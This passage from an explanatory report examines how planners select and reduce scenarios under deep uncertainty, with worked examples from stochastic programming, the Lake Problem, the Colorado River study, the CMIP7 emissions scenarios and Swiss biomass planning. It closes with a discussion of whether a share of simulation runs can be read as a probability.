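where the distances are those between every pair of scenarios in the set and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The average alone would reward duplicates. Suppose four scenarios lie on a line from 0 to 1. Two at each end have an average distance of 0.67, while four evenly spaced ones have only 0.56. But the smallest distance is 0 for the first set and 0.33 for the second. With *w* at 0.5, the duplicates score 0.33 and the even set scores 0.44.

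### Replacing scenarios with their neighbours

Stochastic programming is a type of optimisation that finds the plan with the lowest expected cost over a list of scenarios with probabilities. The list is often too long for the optimiser, so scenario reduction shortens it. The classical version keeps the subset that minimises the total distance from each dropped scenario to the nearest kept one, weighted by the dropped scenario's probability. It then adds each dropped scenario's probability to that of the nearest kept one.

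Suppose the town is sizing a desalination plant and has five scenarios for the worst daily shortfall in water.

| Scenario | Shortfall, million litres a day | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30% |
| B | 2 | 25% |
| C | 3 | 20% |
| D | 7 | 15% |
| E | 12 | 10% |

The optimiser can handle only two. If the engineers keep B and D, then A and C are nearest to B, and E is nearest to D, so the total is

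0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.3.

The next-best pair, B and E, scores 1.55. The reduced problem therefore keeps B and D, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. With five scenarios the engineers can check all ten pairs by hand, but there are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 10 scenarios from 500, so larger problems need integer optimisation or an approximate search.

The distance calculation doesn't account for the decision the town will base on the scenarios. Suppose each million litres of daily capacity costs €1 million and each million litres of unmet demand costs €20 million. With all five scenarios, the best plant has a capacity of 12 million litres a day and an expected cost of €12 million. With only B and D, the best plant has a capacity of 7 million. Across the original five scenarios, that smaller plant costs €7 million to build plus an expected €10 million in shortages, since it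 falls 5 million litres short in scenario E, for a total 42% higher. Keeping B and E would have led to the 12-million-litre plant, although the distance rule selects B and D.

*Optimized Scenario Reduction* (Zhang, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2023) shows how choosing scenarios by the distance between their parameters can misjudge the expected cost. In its example, three equally likely scenarios have parameter values of 0, 40 and 100. The two extremes cost the same, and the middle one costs less. The distance rule drops either 0 or 40, because they are closest together, and the estimate of the expected cost is wrong in both cases. Keeping 40 and either extreme, with the extreme counted twice, gives the exact expected cost.

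Their method calculates what each plan in a pool of candidates would cost in every scenario. It then chooses and weights a few scenarios to match every candidate's average cost over the full list as closely as possible. They tested it on two versions each of a production-routing problem and a facility-location problem, keeping 10 to 30 of 500 scenarios. The resulting plans beat those from random selection and from the distance rule by up to 12–14%. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the expected cost of any plan. Using this bound, they proved that their plan was optimal in three of the four problems and within 3.6% of the optimum in the fourth.

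*Learning Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Robust Optimization with Discrete Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same idea to plans chosen for their worst case, without probabilities. It describes a procedure called PRISE, which builds the subset one scenario at a time. At each step, PRISE tries adding each remaining scenario in turn, finds the best plan for each enlarged subset, and keeps the scenario that raises the worst-case cost the most. For the town's plant, it would pick E and then stop, because the plant designed for E copes with every other scenario, so adding another would not raise the worst-case cost.

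In tests, PRISE came within 1% of the worst-case cost for the full list using only 2–8% of the scenarios. Methods that ignored the decision needed two to seven times as many scenarios to do as well. PRISE has to solve an optimisation problem for every candidate at every step, so the researchers trained a neural network, NeurPRISE, to imitate its choices. NeurPRISE was 7 to 200 times as fast, produced plans of competitive quality, and worked on problems up to five times as large as those it was trained on.

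Selecting scenarios quickly does not help much if the simulation is slow. Zhang and colleagues need the cost of each candidate plan in every scenario before they can choose, and NeurPRISE needs solved examples to train on. Their test problems consist of equations that an optimiser can solve directly. The town would have to run its three-hour simulation for every plan and scenario, so it could save runs only in later studies. ROSS, the scenario-selection method described earlier, reduces this computation by choosing scenarios step by step.

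### Designing plans under several scenarios

Planners often optimise a plan for a single reference scenario, usually the best estimate of each parameter, and test it against other futures only afterwards. A plan tuned to one future may do badly in others. Optimising over hundreds of scenarios avoids this but takes a lot of computing, so designing plans under a few chosen scenarios is a compromise.

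Eker and Kwakkel tried it on the Lake Problem, the hypothetical polluted lake that McPhail and colleagues also used. They ran 500 scenarios under each of five random plans, for 2,500 runs with four outcomes each: peak pollution, income, reliability, and how often the town abruptly changes how much it pollutes. They kept the 206 runs in which all four outcomes were in the worse half. Then they searched all of the roughly 72 million sets of four for the most diverse one, measuring distance between outcomes instead of inputs.

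They optimised plans separately for each of these four scenarios and for the reference scenario, then tested the plans on 1,000 new scenarios. Many plans designed under the four chosen scenarios were more robust than those designed under the reference scenario, except on peak pollution, and they offered a wider range of compromises.

Eker and Kwakkel then repeated the search with four scenarios picked at random. The carefully selected scenarios had produced 37 plans, and the random ones produced 53. Each group contained one plan that ranked in the better half on all four outcomes by one robustness measure, and two by the other measure, maximum regret. Good plans therefore made up a larger share of the first group, but Eker and Kwakkel found no significant advantage for careful selection on this problem. Most of the improvement apparently came from using several scenarios, regardless of which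 ones.

They suggest that features of the lake model explain the result, for instance that the town's pollution affects the outcomes more than the uncertain parameters do. Their selection may also have distinguished between futures less well than it appears to. The abrupt-change outcome depends only on the plan, and they compared runs from five different plans, so some of the diversity they measured was between plans rather than futures. They also drew only one random set of four, and another draw might have done better or worse.

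Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared three ways of designing plans for the same lake. The first optimised for the reference scenario alone. The second added four scenarios, selected by Eker and Kwakkel's method, and optimised for each of the five separately. The third optimised robustness directly over 50 Latin hypercube scenarios. They tested all the plans on 10,000 scenarios and recorded how often each plan met a target on each outcome. The table gives the hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs a group of plans matches or beats, so higher values are better.

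| Scenarios used in the design | Fixed pollution schedule | Rule that resets pollution every ten years | Rule that resets it every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.153 |
| 5, separately | 0.064 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| 50, together | 0.058 | 0.122 | 0.190 |

Searching for plans with five scenarios gave better results than searching with one every time, and the gain was very large for the ten-year rule. It also did better than searching with 50, but partly because it produced far more plans (291 versus 7 for the fixed schedule). When Bartholomew and Kwakkel pooled the plans and discarded any that another plan matched or beat on every outcome, all the plans from the 50-scenario search remained, but only 25 of the 291 did. The 50-scenario search took six to ten times as many runs, and its plans usually did worse in any particular scenario. Bartholomew and Kwakkel recommend using five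 scenarios for most purposes, and the larger search only for a fixed plan when robustness matters most.

Their comparison did not include five random scenarios, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the way they chose the four. They also warn that scenarios picked from the failures of the first plans favour new plans that do well under those conditions but may fail under others. This is a minor problem in the Lake Problem, where all plans fail under much the same conditions, but it could be serious for the town, whose rationing rule and pipeline might fail for different reasons. The town would need a fast surrogate model for any of this, because even the smallest of the three searches took 100,000 runs, which would take 34 years on the town's computer.

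### One chain of events for each outcome

The four scenarios in the Finnish map describe only end states, so someone still has to write the events that lead to each one. Abdelwahed and colleagues' program, Polyscene, also generates those events. The analyst lists the types of event that can happen, what each one requires and changes, what each actor wants, and which drivers distinguish one future from another. The program then finds every combination of driver states that a chain of events can reach within a fixed number of steps, and returns one chain for each.

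In each chain, an actor's action must serve its aims, respond to something done to it or prepare for a later action that does. Each action must also be connected to an earlier one. The ending must change something the client cares about and differ from the future the client expects. The program doesn't rank the chains by likelihood. An earlier IBM system, the Scenario Planning Advisor, ranked its chains using likelihoods estimated by analysts, then clustered similar chains into scenarios.

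Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on past events. They gave it six countries (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States) as they stood on 1 January 2021, and 65 types of event, from public statements to attacks. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war, which makes 32,768 possible combinations. Using at most five events, the program reached eight of these combinations, five with one war and three with two. Five pairs are at war in at least one of the eight, and three of those pairs did fight by 1 January 2026.

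The program's starting point came mostly from an automated database of news events. Software classified each pair of countries by how hostile the previous week's reported dealings had been, and seven of the 15 pairs were already hostile or tense.

| Pair | Relation at the start | At war in an outcome | War by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran and Israel | hostile | yes | yes |
| Iran and the United States | hostile | yes | yes |
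| Iran and Ukraine | hostile | yes | no |
| Russia and Ukraine | tense | yes | yes |
| Russia and the United States | tense | yes | no |
| Russia and Israel | tense | no | no |
| China and the United States | tense | no | no |
| The other eight pairs | neutral | no | no |

Most of the program's apparent foresight came from its starting data. Five pairs picked at random from all 15 would have included all three wars 2.2% of the time. But anyone following the news in 2020 would have started with the seven strained pairs, and five picked at random from those would have included all three wars 29% of the time. The program left out two strained pairs that stayed at peace, but it also included two wars that did not happen.

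Abdelwahed and colleagues also chose the set of countries after the wars had taken place, so the choice partly reflects hindsight. They count two countries as having been at war if each struck the other's forces or territory, which includes Iran and the United States for their three days of fighting in June 2025. The program used a stricter standard for its starting point, requiring each side to use force at least 280 times in a week. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

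The set missed most of the overlap between the wars. One of its outcomes has Iran fighting both Israel and the United States, but none combines the war in Ukraine with either of the others. All three wars were under way at once from 22 to 24 June 2025. A limit of seven events raises the number of outcomes to 11. One of these combines the war in Ukraine with the war between Iran and the United States, but none includes all three wars. Abdelwahed and colleagues chose a limit of five because it is the smallest at which an outcome can contain two wars. But any limit excludes long chains of small steps that may be just as plausible as short ones.

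The chain of events leading to an ending deserves less weight than the ending itself. In the chain that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia, and then Russia masses its forces and attacks. Russia did mass forces on the border in 2021, but the program returns the first valid chain it finds, and a different computer setting can produce another chain with the same ending.

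A second trial examined how disruption to a shipping route could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. For the Suez Canal, the program returned three outcomes: the canal closed, ships diverted, or both. Container ships began diverting from the Red Sea in December 2023, which matches one of these outcomes. The program could hardly have missed it, because the three outcomes cover every combination of closure and diversion except no disruption. Also, in the program's scenario a blocked canal caused the diversion, but the real cause was attacks on ships.

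The third driver was whether the manufacturer would have to stop a production line, and none of the outcomes included a stop. In January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin all halted plants in Europe because parts or materials arrived late. In the model, this can happen only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, so the five-event limit rules out a stop. Raising the limit would not add events missing from the analyst's list. When drought restricted the Panama Canal in 2024, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by rail. The program could not have produced that response because the list did not include the railway.

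## Scenario choice in water, climate and energy planning

Researchers chose most of the problems described so far to test methods. Planners have to choose scenarios by a deadline, for people who may dispute the choice. A recent federal study of the Colorado River used 400 scenarios, the world's climate modelling centres have settled on seven, and a research group in Zurich ran 1,000 to advise on Swiss energy policy.

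### Four hundred futures for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the south-western United States and north-western Mexico. The rules for its main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs their dams, published a draft environmental study of possible replacements. The study does not assign probabilities to future flows. According to the Bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix on decision making under deep uncertainty, the river will probably carry less water, but nobody knows how much less or how soon, and scientists disagree on how to express the probabilities.

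The Bureau therefore used 400 sequences of river flow, drawn from five sources, to test each option for running the reservoirs. Each sequence gives the river's natural flow, before dams and water users alter it, for every year from 2027 to 2060. The Bureau measured how widely each option met its goals and looked for the flows in which it failed.

| Source | Where its flows come from | Available | Used |
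|---|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | The years 1988–2023, replayed | 36 | 36 |
| CMIP5-LOCA | Climate projections fed through a hydrological model | 64 | 64 |
| Drying with Variability | Past flows, with a continuing decline and larger swings | 100 | 100 |
| Paleo Drought Resampled | Random draws from the drought of 1576–1600, known from tree rings | 100 | 50 |
| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | Older climate projections, in wet and dry patterns from tree rings | 5,600 | 150 |

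Each source has a weakness. *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025), Maven's Notebook's report on a water agency's meeting, notes that climate projections can pick up biases when modellers translate them to mountainous country, and that simple statistical adjustments for warming can miss abrupt effects. The Stress Test starts one sequence in each year of the 1988–2023 record and loops back to 1988 at the end, so all 36 sequences contain the same droughts at different dates. The Bureau commissioned Drying with Variability from a project with Utah State University after finding that none of the existing sources combined a long decline with swings that stay as large as today's or grow.

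The Bureau kept the first three sources whole because earlier studies had used some of them and because they provide useful storylines of how the river might decline. Together they left gaps, so the Bureau looked for 200 more sequences unlike the ones it already had.

### Adding the sequence that differs most

The Kennard–Stone algorithm (1969) adds one sequence at a time. At each step, it measures the distance from each remaining candidate to the nearest sequence already chosen, and adds the candidate with the largest distance. If none have been chosen yet, it starts with the two candidates that are farthest apart.

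Suppose two numbers describe each sequence: its average annual flow and the flow in its driest year, both in millions of acre-feet. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) The set already contains sequence A, with values 14 and 7, and sequence B, with 12 and 5. It has room for two more, chosen from four candidates.

| Candidate | Average flow | Driest year | First score | Score after adding D |
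|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 13 | 6 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| D | 9 | 4 | 3.16 | |
| E | 9 | 5 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| F | 16 | 5 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

D's distance to B, the nearer of A and B, is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16. This is the highest score, so the algorithm adds D. E is almost as far from A and B, but it is only 1.00 from D, so its score drops and the algorithm adds F next. Taking the two highest initial scores would have given D and E, which describe nearly the same river.

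The algorithm is deterministic, so anyone with the same data can reproduce the selection. It also tends to select extreme candidates, because the candidate farthest from all the others usually lies at the edge of the data.

The Bureau described each sequence with 13 numbers, calculated from the natural flow over 2027–2056 at Lees Ferry, just below Lake Powell:

- the driest single year, and the average flow in the driest 5, 10 and 20 consecutive years;
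- the wettest single year, and the average flow in the wettest 5, 10 and 20 consecutive years;
- the medians of the running averages over 2, 5, 10 and 20 years;
- the average over the whole thirty years.

Many of these rise and fall together. A sequence with a very dry 20-year stretch will nearly always have a low thirty-year average too, and ordinary distance would count the same dryness several times over. The Bureau used the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for this. Between two sequences with statistics *x* and *y*, it is

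*d* = √((*x* − *y*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *y*)),

where *S* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each statistic varies and how closely each pair varies together.

Two statistics, both measured in standard deviations, might have a correlation of 0.9. If one sequence is one standard deviation drier than another on both, the ordinary distance between them is 1.41, but the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 because the second difference adds almost no information to the first. If the sequence is one standard deviation drier on one statistic and one standard deviation wetter on the other, the ordinary distance is still 1.41, but the Mahalanobis distance is 4.47. The algorithm therefore favors unusual combinations, such as a high long-run average with a severe drought in the middle.

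The correction can go too far when two statistics are near duplicates, as the 20-year median and the 30-year average may be. At a correlation of 0.99, being a tenth of a standard deviation high on one and a tenth low on the other counts for more than being a full standard deviation drier on both. Small disagreements between the two statistics can then decide which sequence is included.

None of the 13 numbers measures when a drought starts, so the algorithm would treat a ten-year drought starting in 2027 much like one starting in 2045, although the first would come while the reservoirs are nearly empty.

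### Which wet years to believe

Before picking the last 150 sequences, the Bureau removed 996 of the 5,600 candidates for being too wet. A sequence stayed only if its wettest year was below 26.45 million acre-feet, its wettest two years averaged under 26.11, its wettest five under 24.61, and all thirty years under 16.47. Those limits were the highest values in the Stress Test, Paleo Drought and Drying with Variability sources. The Bureau considered the higher flows dubious and did not want them to shift the set towards wetter futures.

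Filtering before running Kennard–Stone makes sense because the algorithm picks the most unusual sequences first, so it would probably have picked many of the doubtful ones early. But the limits skew dry, because two of the three sources used to set them describe drought or decline by design, and the third replays a period 11% drier than the record since 1906. The Bureau does not describe a matching filter for sequences that look too dry.

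The Bureau also didn't apply the limits to CMIP5-LOCA, which it had already kept in full. Average flows in the final set run from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year, compared with 14.6 for 1906–2024, and CMIP5-LOCA supplies most of the wettest sequences. The set therefore still contains futures wet enough to test whether Glen Canyon Dam would have to use its spillway, but how many depends on which climate projections the Bureau trusted.

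About half the 400 sequences are drier on average than 1988–2024, and more than a quarter are drier than 2000–2024, the driest stretch in the modern record. For every duration from two to twenty years, at least half of the sequences contain a spell drier than any of that length since 1906. These proportions result from the mix of sources and may not show how likely such conditions are.

The Bureau then chose one source, Drying with Variability, as the reference for every analysis of where the options fail. Its median flow over the whole period is 12.9 million acre-feet a year, almost the same as the 13.0 of the full set, but the median falls from 13.4 in 2027–2039 to 12.1 in the 2050s. The Bureau argues that planners need to account for further decline because reservoir storage has shrunk since 2000. With the Stress Test as the reference, the same dry years would recur in rotation, with no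 trend.

The 400 sequences describe only river flows. The Bureau of Reclamation also regards future water use in the upper basin as a key uncertainty, but treats it in a separate appendix, *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026). Bonham and colleagues, by contrast, had varied demand and reservoir levels along with the flows.

### Six options and no agreement

The draft named no preferred option because the seven states that share the river could not agree on new rules. The Bureau of Reclamation's final study, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), came out on 31 July and compared six options: no action, basic coordination of the two reservoirs, enhanced coordination, maximum operational flexibility, a supply-driven option, and a new preferred alternative.

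The Bureau concludes that there are several ways to balance water deliveries against storage if conditions improve. If they don't, the balance is harder to strike, and in critically dry futures even large and unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs. The ensemble needs only a few very dry sequences to establish this last point, provided people find them credible.

The preferred alternative is a ten-year framework of ranges and principles, within which the government will issue shorter-term guidelines as conditions change or the states reach an agreement. The Interior Department (2026), the Bureau's parent, adopted it on 21 August 2026 and issued the first guidelines, for operating years 2027 and 2028, the same day. The Bureau had intended the new rules to last about 20 years.

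The shorter period changes what matters for the decision. By the Bureau's own account, river flow dominates the results over horizons of five to thirty years. Over two years, a great deal depends on how full the reservoirs are at the start, and in August their combined contents were lower than at any time since Lake Powell began filling in 1963. In June, Myskow (2026), in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*, had reported the river's worst water year on record. The Interior Department's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) put the year's inflow to Lake Powell at an estimated 3.5 million acre-feet. (That figure allows for upstream reservoirs but not for upstream water use, so it can't be compared directly with the natural flows in the 400 sequences.)

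The states shared the same modelling, and the Bureau had published an online tool that let anyone design operating rules, but the states still did not agree on who should take the cuts. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, reported that the plan might end in court.

### Seven emissions paths for the climate models

Global climate models are much slower to run than a model of two reservoirs. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that researchers can compare the results, which the UN climate panel relies on heavily. For the seventh round, CMIP7, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven scenarios for future emissions and land use. The sixth round had eight, four of which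 had priority.

| Scenario | What defines it |
|---|---|
| High | Emissions as high as plausible if governments roll back climate policy |
| High-to-Low | High emissions until the second half of the century, then a rapid fall to net-zero CO₂ in 2100 |
| Medium | Policies frozen as they stood in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium emissions until 2040, then a gradual fall to net-zero CO₂ in 2100 |
| Low | Warming likely to stay below 2 °C, with no return to 1.5 °C this century |
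| Very Low | Warming of 1.5 °C in 2100, after exceeding it by as little as plausible |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming of 1.5 °C in 2100, after exceeding it by more |

Even seven scenarios require a lot of computing. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modelling centres to run every scenario to at least 2150 and encourage five or more runs of each from different starting conditions, to separate the effect of emissions from chance variation in the weather. With five runs per scenario, one model needs 35 runs and about 4,400 simulated years, before any of the requested extensions to 2500.

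People chose the seven scenarios without a selection algorithm. Discussion began at a meeting in Reading in June 2023 and continued through webinars, an advisory group of around 80 people and several rounds of review. The organisers wanted each scenario to be internally consistent and the set to span a wide range of plausible emissions. They also wanted the scenarios to give distinguishable results in climate models, a criterion that resembles the minimum-distance rule in the diversity measures described earlier. For the sixth round, researchers had proposed a gap of 0.25–0.3 °C between neighbouring scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that some gaps may now be smaller, especially among the three low scenarios, and leave open whether the model results for these will be distinguishable.

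"Plausible" here means having a non-negligible likelihood, which Van Vuuren and colleagues call a subjective judgment. They don't give probabilities because the methods for estimating them depend on choices that researchers do not widely agree on. They expect people to find the High and Very Low scenarios less likely than those in between.

The new set of scenarios covers a narrower range than the previous set. Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the old top scenario, because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have not followed that path. Many of the old low-emission paths are also out of date, since emissions in the 2020s have not fallen as those paths required. In a simple climate model, central estimates of warming in 2100 range from about 1.5 °C to almost 3.5 °C across the new set.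 *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, notes that warming could still exceed 4 °C because the climate's response is uncertain.

The scenarios also deliberately leave out the damage that climate change does to farming, energy use and economic growth. Researchers who study that damage will use the scenarios as inputs, so including it would count it twice, and the economic models represent it only partly anyway. The omission matters most for the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest, and Van Vuuren and colleagues say that this scenario is plausible only if there is none. They also leave solar geoengineering to another project and don't vary assumptions about fairness between countries, mainly because climate models do not respond consistently to where emissions occur. The Medium scenario ignores national pledges not backed by policy.

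Many different societies could produce the same emissions, but the set needs only one version of each emissions path. Economic modelling teams produced several versions, and the organisers chose one as the "marker" to pass to the climate models. The stated purpose of the High scenario is to be as high as plausible, yet the organisers chose a world of nationalism and regional conflict over one of rapid growth powered by fossil fuels, which often gave slightly higher emissions. They did so because people in the divided world would find it harder to adapt, which makes the scenario more useful to people studying harm.

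Surrogate models could fill in paths between the seven scenarios but cannot yet replace them. Van Vuuren and colleagues point out that surrogates have few training examples in which temperatures rise and then fall. Several of the seven scenarios follow this pattern, so the full models have to run them first.

### A thousand energy systems for Switzerland

Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, asked how Switzerland should use its wood residues, manure, sewage sludge and other biomass to reach net-zero emissions in 2050 without nuclear power. Their model finds the cheapest energy system for a given scenario by solving linear equations and inequalities, and is fast enough to run thousands of times.

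The uncertain parameters include energy demand, the discount rate, import prices, the supply of each resource, and the cost of each technology. Plastic recycling, for example, ranges from 0 to 90%, and the amount of CO₂ the country can export for storage ranges from 50% to 150% of the central estimate of 11.7 million tonnes a year. Wiest and colleagues list more than fifty such ranges, not counting the costs of individual technologies. They drew 1,000 scenarios with a Latin hypercube sample, treating all values in each range as equally likely and all parameters as independent.

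The study first found the cheapest system for each of 1,000 scenarios. All of these systems used all the available biomass, but the amount turned into liquid fuel ranged from 0 to 24.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A decision tree then sorted the systems into five strategies. The Fuel & Chemicals strategy, for example, puts at least 11.0 TWh into liquid fuel and at least 4.1 TWh into chemicals. Finally, the study solved every scenario again with each strategy imposed, with today's pattern of biomass use, and with no biomass, for a total of 8,000 optimisations including the first 1,000. Regret is the extra cost of a system compared with the cheapest one for the same scenario.

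| Strategy | Share of scenarios in which it is cheapest | Average regret | 90th percentile | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel & Chemicals | 26.2% | 39 | 115 | 562 |
| Biomethane | 10.6% | 55 | 96 | 677 |
| Biofuel | 20.9% | 59 | 150 | 702 |
| Chemicals | 26.2% | 65 | 197 | 816 |
| Hydrogen | 11.7% | 186 | 351 | 593 |
| Today's use | 0% | 3,206 | 4,215 | 5,310 |
| No biomass | 0% | 5,268 | 6,532 | 7,963 |

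The regrets are in millions of Swiss francs a year. Fuel & Chemicals does best or ties for best on every measure except the 90th percentile, where Biomethane does better. The differences among the leading four are small, and their order could change with a different mix of scenarios. Excluding biomass raises total costs by 13% on average, which implies a total of around 40 billion francs. An average regret of 39 million francs is therefore about 0.1% of total costs.

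Today's pattern, mostly heating and combined heat and power, has a regret of at least 1,454 million francs in every scenario. This is well above the highest regret of any of the five strategies, so no reweighting of these 1,000 scenarios could put it ahead.

However, continuing today's biomass use performs poorly partly because of how Wiest and colleagues defined it. They fixed today's use at 19 TWh, while between 27.5 and 31.3 TWh is available in the scenarios, so about a third of the biomass goes unused. Judging by the cost of doing without biomass altogether, the unused third could account for up to roughly 1.9 billion of the 3.2 billion francs of average regret. That would still leave at least about 1.3 billion francs, far more than any of the five strategies costs. The first set of optimisations also supports the conclusion about heating, since biomass for low-temperature heat exceeded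 1 TWh in fewer than 2% of the systems.

The regrets of the five strategies are probably too low for a country that must choose before it knows the future, because in each scenario the model adjusts everything the strategy leaves open with full knowledge of prices and supplies. Wiest and colleagues tested a stricter version in which each strategy fixes the share of biomass going to each use. Average regrets rose three- to fivefold, but Fuel & Chemicals still ranked first and Hydrogen last of the five.

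The availability of CO₂ storage had the most influence on which strategy did best, though no single parameter explained much of the regret. Making hydrogen from biomass releases the carbon, so it is the best strategy only when storage is plentiful. Chemicals do well when storage is scarce because they keep the carbon in products. The charts comparing strategies under pairs of conditions split the 1,000 scenarios into 49 cells of about 20 each, so small differences between cells mean little.

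The study's weak point is that it samples parameters independently. A trade dispute could cut off imports of fossil fuel, synthetic fuel and chemicals together, but with independent draws all three would fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges in only about one of the 1,000 scenarios, so the averages hardly reflect such a future. Wiest and colleagues acknowledge that real uncertainties are correlated and that this can change the best route to net zero.

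### What each group could check

| | Colorado River | Climate scenarios | Swiss biomass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | How the 400 flows compare with the record since 1906, and whether gaps remain between the sources | Whether emissions paths fit recent trends, and roughly how much warming each brings | Whether the order of strategies changes with the measure of regret or a stricter definition |
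| Assumed | That the five sources span what the river may do, and that the wettest projections are wrong | That expert judgement can find the edges of the plausible, and that warming does no economic damage | That the ranges are right, and the parameters independent and evenly spread |

The Bureau and the Swiss group could both test every option in every scenario, so they could find out where an option fails. The climate centres can't do this. Their seven scenarios provide common inputs for thousands of later studies rather than a comparison of options, so agreement among the users mattered as much as the spread of the set.

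The Bureau's appendix includes no test of whether adding another 200 sequences would have changed the results. The nearest evidence is the Lake Mead test by Bonham and colleagues, but they chose their subsets to resemble a larger set, while Kennard–Stone picks sequences that differ from those already chosen.

Only the climate modellers had an earlier set of scenarios to compare with actual events. Emissions had stayed below the old high path and above many of the old low ones. The comparison was possible partly because the sixth round took so long to get from emissions data to finished climate runs that the years 2015 to 2020, which the scenarios had projected, had already passed when the results appeared.

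## Whether a share of runs can be read as a probability

If the rationing rule fails in 40 of the town's 200 runs, someone will probably tell the council that the rule has a 20% chance of failing. The theorems about random runs support that statement only for the distribution the engineers drew the runs from. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the share also applies to the real future. Comparing past scenarios with what happened settles part of the question.

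### One simulation, two failure rates

In an invented example, two consultancies use the same simulation of the reservoir, in which the rule fails whenever average rainfall is below 580 mm a year. Both spread their runs evenly across a range of average rainfall. The first takes its range from the town's records, 520 to 820 mm, and 20% of its runs fail because 60 of those 300 mm lie below 580. The second takes its range from climate projections, 400 to 800 mm, and 45% of its runs fail because 180 of those 400 mm lie below 580. Both consultancies have described the simulation correctly, but neither has learned how likely it is that rainfall will average less than 580 mm.

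Even if everyone agrees on the range, the share of runs that fail depends on which quantity the engineers spread their runs over. Suppose instead that the rule fails if the town's pipes last less than 40 years on average, and that everyone expects them to last between 25 and 100. If the engineers spread their runs evenly over the lifetime, the rule fails in 20% of them, because 15 of the 75 years in the range fall below 40. A colleague might describe the same pipes by the share that the town must replace each year, which runs from 1% to 4%. A 40-year lifetime means replacing 2.5% a year, so the rule fails in half of the runs if they are spread evenly over the replacement rate. Engineers who know nothing more about the pipes therefore can't simply treat all values as equally likely.

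### The case for attaching probabilities

The UN climate panel, the IPCC, assigned no probabilities to the 40 emissions scenarios it published in 2000. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year, arguing that people who must decide how much to spend on avoiding dangerous warming need to know how likely it is. If the experts who built the scenarios won't estimate the odds, he argued, readers who know less will.

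Some readers have treated a share of runs as a probability. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*, a 2026 post about a retired high-emissions scenario, acknowledges that nobody knows where the world was heading within the range of scenarios without new climate policy. It then takes the average of that range, about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, as the most defensible starting point, and concludes that policy and technology have cut expected warming by about 0.7 °C instead of 1.7 °C. *The fiscal implications of stringent climate policy* (2023) assumes that each model in the panel's database is equally likely. It does not correct for reporting bias, which can arise when modellers who find a target impossible submit no scenario for it.

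In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that a few detailed storylines leave readers too confident that the future will resemble one of them, because each added detail makes a story feel more probable while making it less so. They preferred explicit estimates of uncertainty, including subjective probabilities.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the 2000 scenarios, replied to Schneider that natural scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can rerun a century of social change. Emissions also depend partly on what the scenarios' readers decide, so a government that asks how likely high emissions are is asking partly about its own choices. Schneider's side can answer that a subjective probability is a degree of confidence, which needs no repeated trials, and that a council that builds a pipeline has acted on one even if it never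 wrote it down.

In *Large uncertainty in warming outcomes of current policies and emission pledges*, from the Norwegian climate research institute CICERO, Ida Sognnaes warns that falsely precise estimates during the 2021 climate summit may have led countries to believe they were making good progress. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) describes a 2022 study that calculated probabilities for the main emissions pathways by comparing the emissions each pathway requires with a probabilistic set of emissions from economic models. A pathway gets a high probability if it lies where those models put most of their emissions, so the result depends on the modellers' assumptions, such as the future price of solar panels.

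### Possibilities and minimum ranges

The philosopher Gregor Betz holds that an ensemble can show at most what is possible. If the simulation fits everything we know about the reservoir, one run in which the reservoir empties establishes that it could empty, and another 89 such runs add nothing. That condition is hard to meet because every simulation contains simplifications that its builders know to be false. A run on its own may therefore provide only a hypothesis that nobody has yet refuted. Joel Katzav and colleagues have argued that probability distributions for long-term climate projections usually go beyond the evidence, and that scientists should often report real possibilities instead.

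On this reading the two consultancies agree, because both found that the rule can fail. But the council gets little guidance, since the pipeline and the desalination plant can also fail in some possible future. A defender of this reading can reply that some possibilities have better support than others. A drought that has already happened deserves more attention than one that appears in a single run, and the council could choose the plan whose worst well-supported outcome is least bad. This approach is workable, although people who disagree about probabilities will often disagree about which possibilities to take seriously.

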